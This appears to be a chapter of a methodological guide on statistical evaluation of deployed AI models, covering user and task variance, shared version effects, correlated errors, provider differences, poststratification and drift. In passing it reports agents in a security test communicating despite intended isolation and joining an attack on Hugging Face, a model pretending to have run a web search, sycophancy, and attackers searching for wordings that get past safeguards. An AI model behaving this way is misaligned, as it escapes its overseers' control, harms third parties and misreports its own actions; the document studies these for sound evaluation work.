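A product's logs may contain hundreds of conversations per user, but users choose their own tasks. If no two users share a task, u_i and the average difficulty of user i's tasks can be estimated only as a sum, as with the effect of Portuguese and the peculiarities of deployment 10. In the earlier example with 100 users, the heaviest users had a failure rate of 6% and the others 1%. The heaviest users may phrase their requests badly or bring harder tasks, and longer logs would not separate these explanations.

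People also choose when to use a model. Someone who uses it only when stuck will succeed less often on tasks where they use it than on tasks where they don't, even if it improves their chances every time.

A company that wants to forecast complaints doesn't need to separate the effects of users and tasks, because its customers will keep choosing their own tasks. To reduce failures, however, it needs to know whether they come from how people use the model, where better guidance would help, or from the difficulty of the tasks, where a more capable model would help. The cleanest way to separate the two is to assign tasks to users at random. Otherwise, the evaluator needs enough tasks shared by many users to estimate each task's difficulty.

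### Who gained from ComplLLM's hints

*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) reports the variance components from an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a language model, ComplLLM, to point out evidence that an earlier judgement had missed. They asked 232 people to decide whether the last reply in each of 28 chatbot conversations was toxic. Participants always saw a verdict from one group of human annotators. For seven conversations, they saw only that verdict. For seven each of the others, they also saw hints from ComplLLM, hints from a rival method, or an AI system's bare prediction. The researchers assigned conversations at random and varied the order of the four conditions.

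Participants were right 49.8% of the time without AI help and 60.9% with ComplLLM's hints. The other two kinds of help made no clear difference. The fitted model has the form given above, with these standard deviations:

| Source of differences | Standard deviation (log-odds) | 95% interval | Odds ratio for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI help (intercept) | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.24 | 1.11 |
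| Participants' benefit from ComplLLM (slope) | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Difficulty of the conversations | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.60 | 1.62 |

An odds ratio of 1.11 means that someone one standard deviation better than typical without help would be right only 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. A conversation one standard deviation easier than typical would raise accuracy from 50% to 62%, about as much as ComplLLM's hints did on average.

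The average benefit of the hints was 0.45, an odds ratio of 1.57. Combining it with the slope's standard deviation gives the benefit for different users, all starting from 50%:

| User | Odds ratio | Accuracy with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.57 | 61% |
| One standard deviation above average benefit | 2.48 | 71% |
| One standard deviation below | 0.99 | 50% |
| At the top of the middle 95% | 3.86 | 79% |
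| At the bottom of the middle 95% | 0.64 | 39% |

The 95% interval for the average odds ratio runs from 1.34 to 1.84, while the middle 95% of individual odds ratios runs from 0.64 to 3.86. The first range reflects epistemic uncertainty about the average, and the second mostly reflects variability between individuals.

According to the fitted model, the hints make about one user in six less accurate. This estimate is not very reliable. Across the interval for the slope standard deviation, it ranges from 2% (at 0.21) to 25% (at 0.67). It also depends on the assumption that benefits follow a bell curve, which puts some users below zero even if the hints harmed no one and some people just ignored them, for a benefit of zero. Guo and colleagues describe the differences more cautiously, as dramatic improvement for some participants and minimal gains for others.

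The small intercept doesn't show that people are equally good at this task either. Without help, they were no more accurate than a coin toss, so careful participants may have had little chance to stand out. Part of the slope may then reflect general care or skill that improves accuracy only when there is something useful to act on. Since each participant saw ComplLLM's hints in a single block of seven conversations, a lapse of concentration during that block would also look like a low benefit from the hints.

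The experiment also can't identify which participants gained most. If everyone had the same 61% chance of being right in each conversation, about seven of the 232 would still get all seven right by luck. By a rough calculation, partial pooling would give only about a quarter of the weight to a participant's own seven answers and the rest to the average benefit.

### A laboratory trial with two separate groups

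Some skills take so long to learn that nobody can be tested both with and without a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on the same five laboratory tasks, one with language models and the internet and the other with only the internet.

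The primary outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks together, with a random effect for each participant. They had not planned this analysis. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32, although the observed ratio was below 1. Partial pooling caused this reversal, because the group with language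 models did better on four of the five tasks.

This is reasonable if the tasks are exchangeable in how much the models help, but there is some reason to doubt that. In the transcripts, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for one task, whereas for another the models often recommended the wrong materials. Five tasks are also very few for estimating how much the benefit varies between tasks.

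The width of the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 reflects both uncertainty about the average benefit and real differences between tasks and participants. Hong and colleagues describe the interval as a prediction for participants and tasks outside the trial. The average benefit is uncertain because few people succeeded at the harder tasks, and a larger trial would reduce that uncertainty. Real differences between tasks also widen the interval, and testing more people on the same five tasks would not remove them. Differences in participants' skill matter less if the prediction averages over many people than if it compares one person with another. It isn't possible to tell from the interval alone how much each source contributes.

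Each participant belonged to only one group, so the data cannot determine how much the benefit varies between people. Hong and colleagues take 2.62 as a likely upper limit for a typical task, not for the most-helped novice, who could gain much more. Suppose language models turned 2% of novices from certain failures into certain successes and did nothing for anyone else. In a group of 77, that would add one or two completions, too few to distinguish from luck in a trial of this size. The results also come from mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

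A trial with separate groups can still compare the average benefit between types of participants if it recorded their characteristics beforehand. Hong and colleagues did this for the cell-culture task, where 69% of participants succeeded with language models and 55% without. They found no significant evidence that the benefit depended on nonverbal reasoning or on earlier experience with biology or language models. But the standard error of that 14-point benefit is about 8 points. If the researchers split the participants in half, the difference in benefit between the halves would have a standard error of about 16 points, so only a difference of about 30 points or more would have been significant.

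They also checked whether participants who used the language models more did better, but the result was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). Even a clear association would have been hard to interpret, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

### A model alone and in users' hands

Users can fail to make good decisions even when a model gives them good answers. In Guo and colleagues' test data for ComplLLM, a statistical rule that combined the annotators' verdict with ComplLLM's hints was right 87.8% of the time, while people who saw the same kind of information were right 60.9% of the time. An AI system that gave only predictions did about as well on its own as the statistical rule, but participants who saw its predictions scored only 48.2%.

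Some of this gap may come from the choice of conversations. The annotators' verdict alone was right in 84.7% of the test data, so if participants saw typical conversations, they could have scored higher by copying that verdict. Either they often overruled the verdict or their conversations were unusually hard. To measure how much accuracy is lost between model and user, an evaluator needs to score both on the same cases.

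Users can also disagree about whether an answer is useful. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' advice to people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. They asked 114 people with experience of such abuse how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Three or four people rated each answer, and the intraclass correlation was below 0.4, so most of the variance came from differences between people rating the same answer rather than between answers.

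When each person rates each answer only once, random inconsistency can't be distinguished from a real difference in what suits each person. The participants' comments suggest that real differences played a part. One answer recommended getting a separate phone plan, and a participant whose spouse paid the bills expected that to start an argument. Answers that experts had rated as perfect did not get significantly better ratings from participants, although there were only 22 such answers. A single usefulness score, whether from experts or averaged across users, would hide these differences between people.

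### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use *simulated users*, language models that play the part of a user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) used them to test whether chatbots keep their positions on contested topics over five turns of conversation. An LLM judge classified each chatbot's final position as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

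When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user twice with identical settings, the two verdicts matched in 117 of 148 cases, or 79.1%. When two different language models played the user, the verdicts matched about 73% of the time on average. Using a different model as the user added about 6 points of disagreement to the 21 points between repeated runs. This 6-point estimate is imprecise because the margin of error on the 79.1% alone is about 6.5 points either way. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini matched each other 81.0% of the time, more often than Claude Opus 4.6 matched itself.

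Nogueira and colleagues conclude that most of the noise comes from the conversation and little from the choice of simulated user. That holds for a single verdict, but a consistent difference between simulated users matters more over many conversations, as it does between LLM judges. In another of their experiments, simulated users argued against positions that the chatbots already held. Claude Opus 4.6, as the simulated user, persuaded the chatbot in 71.0% of conversations, and a smaller model, Sabiazinho-4, did so in 58.6%. An evaluator who runs thousands of conversations with one simulated user will get a very precise rate, but it may differ by 12 points from the rate with another.

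Those language models all had the same instructions, so the comparison shows how differently they simulate the same kind of user. The results also depend on how the simulated user behaves. When the user stated a view and asked for the chatbot's opinion, the median chatbot took the user's side, whichever side that was, on 50% of topics. When the user argued for the view without asking for an opinion, the figure was 79%.

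In *COMPASS*, a benchmark of 281 travel-planning tasks, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 play users with nine communication styles, such as polite, rude or casual. An assistant succeeded if its plan was among the best 5% of those that met the user's requirements. The standard deviation of the success rate across the nine styles ranged from 13% of the average rate with GPT-5 as the assistant to 43% with Qwen3-8B.

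These percentages appear to include chance error, which could account for much of them. If each style were tested on a separate ninth of the tasks (about 31), chance alone would produce a figure of around 25% for an assistant that succeeds on a third of tasks, and 43% for one that succeeds on 15%. Weak assistants would therefore look sensitive to style even if style made no difference. Subtracting the chance variance, as in the calculation of τ² for Set B, would make the comparison fairer.

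Assistants also did worse when users took more turns to reveal all their requirements. Qin and colleagues grouped conversations by the number of turns this took, so the groups with more turns may have included more tasks with many requirements, which are probably harder. If so, the comparison mixes differences between users with differences between tasks, as comparisons based on product logs do. Whether the simulated user was trusting or suspicious made no significant difference for any assistant.

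To check the simulator, Qin and colleagues had human annotators rate 198 of its messages on scales from 1 to 5. The messages averaged 3.9 for clarity and 3.7 for how well they fitted the conversation. Such ratings can show that individual messages are plausible, but not that simulated users differ from one another as much as real travellers do, or in the same ways. The benchmark's designers chose 108 combinations of behaviours, so a standard deviation estimated from them measures variation among those combinations, not among real travellers.

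The spread among simulated users could be too small, because one language model writes all their messages and has a complete list of what each traveller wants, while real people forget requirements, misread answers and give up. The spread could also be too large if a model instructed to be rude is ruder than almost any customer.

An evaluator can test how well simulated users match real ones by giving the same tasks to the simulated users and a few dozen people, then estimating σ_u and σ_v separately for each group. Until someone has done this for the product being evaluated, simulated users are more useful for finding behaviours to study in people, such as slow disclosure, than for estimating how much real users differ.

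## What follows from many copies sharing the same weights

When thousands of people use a model at once, its operator runs many copies of it, each a separate process on a server. All the copies share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. If the ten deployments in Set B all use one model version, an evaluator who has tested them has tested a single version in ten settings.

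### A shared effect for the version

Let θ_vj be the true failure rate of version v in deployment j. A hierarchical model with a level for versions has the form

θ_vj = μ + g_v + u_vj

Here μ is the average failure rate over all versions and deployments. The *shared effect* g_v raises or lowers the rate by the same amount in every deployment of version v, and u_vj is the effect specific to deployment j of that version. The shared effects have standard deviation γ, and the deployment effects have standard deviation τ, as before. In a logistic model, the same terms would add up to the log-odds of failure.

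If the evaluator tests only one version, μ and g_v appear only as a sum, like the effect of Portuguese and the peculiarities of deployment 10. For M deployments of one version with n conversations in each, the variance of the observed average around μ is

γ² + τ²/M + σ²/(Mn)

More deployments and conversations shrink the second and third terms. Only testing more versions reduces the first.

### A million conversations with one version

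Suppose the average failure rate is 2% and the correlation among conversations with the same version is 0.01. For simplicity, suppose also that each conversation comes from a different deployment, so that any two have only the version in common. Even this small correlation means that failure rates vary across versions with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which is large compared with the 2% average.

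The formula for clustered conversations applies here with versions as the clusters, so n conversations with one version are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating μ. With ρ = 0.01, a thousand conversations with one version are equivalent to 91 independent ones, 10,000 to 99, and a million to just under 100, which is the limit. A thousand conversations with each of five versions would be equivalent to about 455.

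| Claim based on a million conversations with one version | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| This version's failure rate in the contexts sampled | 0.014 |
| The average failure rate over versions of this kind | 1.4 |
| The next version's failure rate | 2.0 |

An operator that will keep using the same version benefits fully from the million conversations, because the rate it wants to know includes g_v. But the estimate is precise only for the contexts in the sample. A million customer-service conversations in English may reveal little about how the same version behaves when it writes code or responds in Portuguese.

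When an evaluator uses results from one version to predict the next, the tested version is a single draw from the distribution of versions. The 2% failure rate in Set B has a standard error of 1.06 points as an estimate for other deployments of the same version. If γ were 1.4, the standard error would be about 2.2 points when the same rate is used to predict the next version's average. The evaluator can't estimate γ from Set B, so they have to estimate it from earlier versions or state it as an assumption.

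### Treating versions as exchangeable

Estimating γ from earlier versions requires those versions to be exchangeable with the next one. The practical test for deployments was to ask, before seeing any results, which is likely to be the worst. By this test, versions are usually not exchangeable, because the oldest is likely to be the worst.

Suppose five successive versions had failure rates of 6%, 4%, 5%, 3% and 2% (invented figures). A statistical model that treats the versions as exchangeable predicts 4% for the sixth, with a standard error of 1.7 points. A straight line fitted to the five rates predicts 1.3%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The straight line probably gives the better prediction, and the evaluator can then treat the versions' deviations from it as exchangeable. But five versions provide little data for estimating both a trend and the spread around it, and a new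 training method could end the trend.

With only a few models, it is hard to estimate precisely how much variation is due to the model, even when nobody is predicting a trend. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six models could distinguish words they had generated from words a user had supplied. Their main analysis treats the six as the only models of interest. In a supplementary analysis, they treated the six as a sample from a wider population and estimated the share of variance in the first experiment that was due to the model. This share was 0.36 for errors in copying the user's word, 0.49 for accuracy in identifying its source, and 0.04 for ratings of how closely two words were related. They warn that with only six models these estimates are "indicative rather than precise".

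By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the share of 0.36 would run from about 0.2 to 0.8 even if the six models were independent draws and the experiment had measured each one perfectly. The draws weren't independent, because four of the models were versions of Google's Gemma 3, in two sizes, each with and without a training method that prepares a model for lower numerical precision, and the other two belong to Meta's Llama family. Ranjan and colleagues found that their main conclusions held in both analyses, but they advise reading those conclusions as specific to these six models.

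*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared the outputs of 13 language models and found that models from the same family resembled one another more than models of the same size did. An evaluator could therefore add a level for families or developers to the hierarchical model, with versions nested inside it. But there are few major developers, so the spread between them would be at least as hard to estimate as the spread between versions.

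The size of the shared effect also depends on the task. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) fitted a hierarchical model to the scores of seven models whose weights anyone can download, using tests in 63 languages. On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance in scores, and a typical model was about 15 points from the average. On reasoning tests, those differences accounted for only 12.7%, while 46.3% came from models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular benchmarks. A single g_v would describe the models fairly well on tests of knowledge and understanding but would miss most of what distinguishes them on reasoning tests.

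Uppadhyay and colleagues consider seven models enough to estimate these variances, which seems optimistic. The same rough calculation gives a range of about 10 to 33 points for the typical difference of 15 points. The seven models also ranged from 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters, so their spread partly reflects which sizes the researchers chose. It would be a poor estimate of γ for successive versions of one product.

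### A thousand deployments

A shared effect matters most to people who care about total harm. Suppose a model runs in a thousand deployments, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in the coming year. If the failures are independent, about 10 deployments will fail, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the 1% is instead the chance of a shared flaw that makes every deployment fail, the expected number of failures is still 10, but either none will fail or all thousand will.

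With N deployments, a failure probability p and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the total is

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when they come from a common flaw. The middle row of the table assumes ρ = 0.01, which arises because all the deployments share a failure rate that is uncertain and follows a beta distribution.

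| | Average failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance of more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% | less than 1 in a million |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 9% | 5% |
| Flaw common to all | 10 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% |

Even the weak correlation more than triples the standard deviation. An operator with one deployment faces the same 1% risk in every row, so it has no reason to care about the difference, but an insurer that covers all thousand operators does. In the first row, a reserve for 20 claims will almost certainly be enough. In the last row, the same reserve would be far too small in the only case where there are claims to pay.

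If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, a year without any would have a probability of only 0.004%, so such a year would be strong evidence against that hypothesis. It would be hardly any evidence against a 1% chance of a common flaw. After that year, the operators could be more confident that this version has no such flaw under the conditions it has run in, but 1% would remain a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next version has one.

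Using several models can limit the damage. If the thousand deployments were split evenly among four unrelated models, each with its own 1% chance of a common flaw, the average number of failures would stay at 10 and the standard deviation would fall by half, to about 50. The chance of at least 250 failures would rise from 1% to nearly 4%, but the chance that all thousand fail would drop from 1% to 1 in 100 million.

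### Errors that different models share

The calculation with four models assumes that they fail independently, which real models don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

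When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions that both got wrong. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. A buyer who picks two suppliers for diversity may therefore get two models that are nearly the same.

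Models can also agree because the test questions are flawed, so some of this agreement isn't evidence of shared flaws in the models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. On one of these questions all 37 chose the same answer, and on six more 36 of them did, in part because the test itself was flawed. The Hugging Face data contain 12,032 questions, the same number as MMLU-Pro, so similar flaws may have raised the agreement there. Flawed questions might also help explain why accurate models agree more, because such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors.

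Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and two models with nothing in common could both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models in the study to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Agreement above that level is better evidence that the two models have something in common.

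Kim and colleagues also simulated what correlated judgments could do to job applicants. Twenty language models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. In the simulation, up to 20 firms offered the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a language model chosen at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random. The 20% figure indicates how often applicants rejected by one model are also rejected by the others, but it doesn't measure error. Some applicants were less suitable for the job, and firms with perfect judgment would all have turned down the same three quarters.

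### When copies affect one another

A shared effect makes the results of different deployments correlated, but the usual model still treats them as independent once the evaluator knows each deployment's rate. This assumption fails when copies can influence one another, which statisticians call *interference*, for example by reading the same files or exchanging messages.

Interference between copies can change the average number of failures as well as the spread. Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 1% chance of doing something harmful by itself, and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more failures among the other copies. The expected 10 initial failures lead to 5 more, those to 2.5 more, and so on, for a total of about 20. If each failure instead caused more than one other on average, failures could spread to a large share of the thousand copies. An evaluator who tests copies in isolation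 would measure the 1% correctly but learn nothing about how failures spread.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

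Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack. A standard error of 1.4 points for that rate would assume 1,200 independent trials, but the agents were in contact, so one agent's decision to join could make others more likely to join. If the attack had not started, the count might have been zero. For estimating how often a group of agents ends up in a joint attack, the incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200.

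The 58% also depends on which agents METR counted. The 1,200 were those that took part in the communication, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The 700 would be at most a few percent of all the agents. Neither percentage estimates the chance that an agent working alone would attempt an attack.

When agents can interact, the natural unit of analysis is the whole group. An evaluator can run many separate groups, each in its own environment, and give each group its own rate in the hierarchical model. This takes a lot of compute, because a run with a thousand agents counts as one unit. Smaller groups need less compute, but some behaviour may appear only above a certain group size.

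### Copies that differ under one name

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that everything sold under one model name behaves identically. Copies with the same weights may run on different chips, at different numerical precision, or with different software around them, and a company may replace the weights without changing the name.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this kind. From 5 August 2025, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse responses. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

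The effect on an overall failure rate could have been tiny at first. Suppose, for illustration, that the model failed in 2% of conversations on the right servers and 10% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, the overall rate would be 2.06%, and a test of 2,000 conversations could not distinguish that from 2%. With 16% going to the wrong servers, the overall rate would be 3.3%.

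The faults affected some users more than others. Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer that user's follow-up requests too. In a hierarchical statistical model with a random effect for each user, the affected users would appear to be worse at using the AI model, although the server caused the difference. An evaluator who tests the AI model in one long session could get hundreds of responses from a faulty server, or none. Starting many new conversations from several accounts, at different times, reduces that risk.

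Customers who reached the same model through other companies' platforms were mostly unaffected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

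In December 2024 the company had found an earlier fault, in which one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable next piece of text. This happened because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit precision and others used 32-bit, so the most probable piece could differ between steps.

Differences are likely to be greater when separate companies serve an open-weight model. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (addresses that accept customers' requests) offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. In the results table, accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, though the caption gives the gap as 12.5 points and attributes it to versions that store numbers in 8 bits. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so chance could account for much of the range. Even with 16 attempts at each problem, the scores of 19 identical endpoints would typically span about 6 points if their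 answers varied between attempts as much as Claude Haiku 4.5's did on AIME problems.

*Model Equality Testing* examined nine providers of Llama models and found that some endpoints' outputs differed more from those of the original weights than a different model's would have. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instabilities at providers the biggest source of evaluation errors. A difference in outputs needn't mean worse quality, though. *DiFR* (2025) found that providers of Llama 3.1 8B differed from a reference copy by varying amounts, and points out that the cause could be heavy compression of the weights or something harmless, such as a different conversation format.

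Providers can also differ in ways that matter to users even when the answers are equally good. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found large differences in speed, maximum input length and error reporting. They work for the company behind AI Ping, the service that supplied their data, and they did not compare the quality of answers. Still, their proposal to identify a service by its provider and date as well as its model name is sensible, and evaluators could use it to define units.

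An evaluator can test whether providers are exchangeable. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 endpoints for 14 open-weight models. The researchers asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and measured how far its answers differed from the pooled answers that other providers of the same model gave on the same day. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the endpoint labels on the answers within each question 1,000 times. If the endpoints are exchangeable, the real difference should be about as large as the differences after shuffling. The audit cost $7.20. Such a test can mislead if most providers alter a model in the same way, because a provider serving the unaltered model would then stand out as the exception.

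If the endpoints differ, the hierarchical model needs another random effect for the endpoint or server, and the evaluator has to record which one handled each conversation. If every deployment has its own provider, the evaluator can separate the deployment effect from the provider effect only by sending the same messages through several providers with the same instructions and tools.

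## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

An evaluator can test the same weights that an operator will run, through the same provider, and still get a failure rate that differs from the rate in use. Predicting the rate in use from the test requires the tested conversations to be exchangeable with the real ones. They may differ because the test covers the wrong mix of contexts, because users respond to the model, or because the model or its uses change after the test. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

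### The wrong mix of contexts

Suppose again that deployments 9 and 10, the two worst in Set B, are the only ones in which the model can look up customer accounts. Conversations with account access made up a fifth of the test. If they make up half of real traffic, the failure rate in use will be much higher than the 2% measured in the test.

*Poststratification* corrects for this. The evaluator divides the data into groups, called strata, estimates a failure rate in each, and averages the rates with weights that match real use:

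θ_use = Σ_k w_k θ_k

Here θ_k is the failure rate in stratum k, and w_k is that stratum's share of real traffic.

| | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of real traffic | Contribution to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account access | 7.5% | 20% | 50% | 3.75 points |
| No account access | 0.6% | 80% | 50% | 0.3 points |
| All conversations | | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |

The corrected rate is about twice the test rate. It is also less precise, with a standard error of about 1.8 points instead of 1.06, because half the weight falls on two deployments, which had failure rates of 4% and 11%. With many strata, such as every combination of language, tool and customer type, some will contain very little data. Survey researchers address this by estimating the strata with a hierarchical model before reweighting, a method called multilevel regression and poststratification.

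Reweighting works only if tested and real conversations are exchangeable within each stratum. If the test contained simple account questions and real customers ask complicated ones, the 7.5% figure is wrong and changing the weights won't correct it.

Poststratification also cannot correct for contexts that the evaluator never sampled. Suppose 10% of real traffic comes from voice calls, which the test left out, and the other 90% has the corrected rate of 4.1%. The overall rate is then 3.7% plus a tenth of the unknown rate for voice calls, so it could be anywhere from 3.7% to 13.7%. A hierarchical model can estimate the rate for voice calls without any data from them, but only by assuming that it comes from the same distribution as the rates for the tested contexts.

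In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users of a free chatbot agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. They compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own recent traffic, and on average the two differed by a factor of roughly three. The errors in the WildChat estimates were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work in which these failures arise.

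### Testing on recorded conversations

The most direct way to get the right mix is to take the test from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
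3. Have an LLM judge count each kind of failure in those responses, and treat the resulting rates as forecasts.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. When the real rate of a type of failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, versus 54% for the company's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused failures before.

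The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some failures are far more common than others and even a crude method would rank them correctly. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. It did have an advantage in the 11 categories where the rates really changed, and was more accurate in 8 of them.

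The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation software and the live product, so a test needs a realistic software environment as well as the right mix of conversations. They also left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so their forecasts, like a test without voice calls, omit part of the model's real use.

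### Users who respond to the model

Poststratification treats the shares w_k as fixed, but people ask for different things when a model changes. Suppose the current model fails on 1% of simple questions and 10% of long tasks, and long tasks make up a tenth of conversations. Its overall failure rate is 1.9%. A new model halves both rates, so it would fail on 0.95% of the old conversations. But users notice that it handles long tasks better and bring more of them, until they make up 40% of conversations. The new model's failure rate in use is then 2.3%, which is higher than the old model's even though the new model fails less often on both kinds of request.

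The rate can also fall as people learn how to phrase requests and stop asking for things the model does badly. Either way, the population of conversations depends on the model, so the evaluator cannot sample it fully before release.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence about the size of this effect. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its predecessor's users and, after release, to conversations from its own users, using the same simulation software both times. The largest difference in any category was a factor of about 2.5. That difference includes any seasonal change as well as adaptation, so for ordinary chat and two similar models, adaptation seems to matter less than errors in the simulated environment. They caution that the result may not carry over to a model with new abilities or tools. Their simulation also stops after one new response, so no user reacts to it.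 In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

People who search for failures are a harder case. Suppose one in a thousand ways of wording a forbidden request gets past a model's safeguards. Someone who tries a single wording has a 0.1% chance of success, but someone who tries a thousand unrelated ones has a 63% chance. A skilled attacker does better still by building on near misses, so the attempts are not exchangeable.

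For attackers, evaluators should estimate the chance that someone with a given amount of skill and time makes the model fail, rather than the average failure rate over conversations. They do this by hiring people, known as a *red team*, to attack the model, and recording how many attempts each success took. A hierarchical statistical model should treat attackers as a separate population from ordinary users.

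A red team is usually tiny compared with the public. If one attempt in 100,000 reveals a weakness, a team of twenty making 100 attempts each has a 2% chance of finding it. Ten thousand outsiders making 100 attempts each will almost certainly find it. A gradual release helps, because the operator can watch a small share of users adapt before everyone has access. But some adaptation appears only at full scale, when a weakness is worth searching for and there are enough people to share it with.

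### Change over time

A failure rate from March may be wrong by September even if the March test was perfect. The developer updates the model, operators edit their instructions and connect new tools, and customers find new uses. To allow for gradual change, the evaluator can let the log-odds of failure move a little each month. If a_t is the log-odds in month t,

a_t = a_{t−1} + d_t

d_t ~ Normal(0, ν²)

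This is a *random walk*. The standard deviation ν states how far the log-odds typically move in a month. Each month the evaluator updates the estimate by taking a weighted average of the new data and the previous estimate. After many months with samples of the same size, the weight K on the new data settles at the value for which

K² / (1 − K) = ν² / s²

where s is the standard error of one month's log-odds. Data from one month earlier have a weight of K(1 − K), data from two months earlier K(1 − K)², and so on.

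Suppose the evaluator samples 2,000 conversations a month from one deployment and finds about 40 failures, which makes s about 0.16.

| Typical monthly change (ν) | Weight on this month | Last month | Two months ago | Everything older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27% | 20% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.16 | 62% | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 8% | 1% | almost none |

Older data count for less because the rate may have changed since the evaluator collected them. A year of logs is useful for a stable product but of little use if the product changes a lot each month. Forecasts are also less certain the further ahead they go. In the middle row, a current estimate of 2% gives a 95% range of 1.4% to 3.0% for next month's true rate, and 0.7% to 5.9% for the rate in twelve months.

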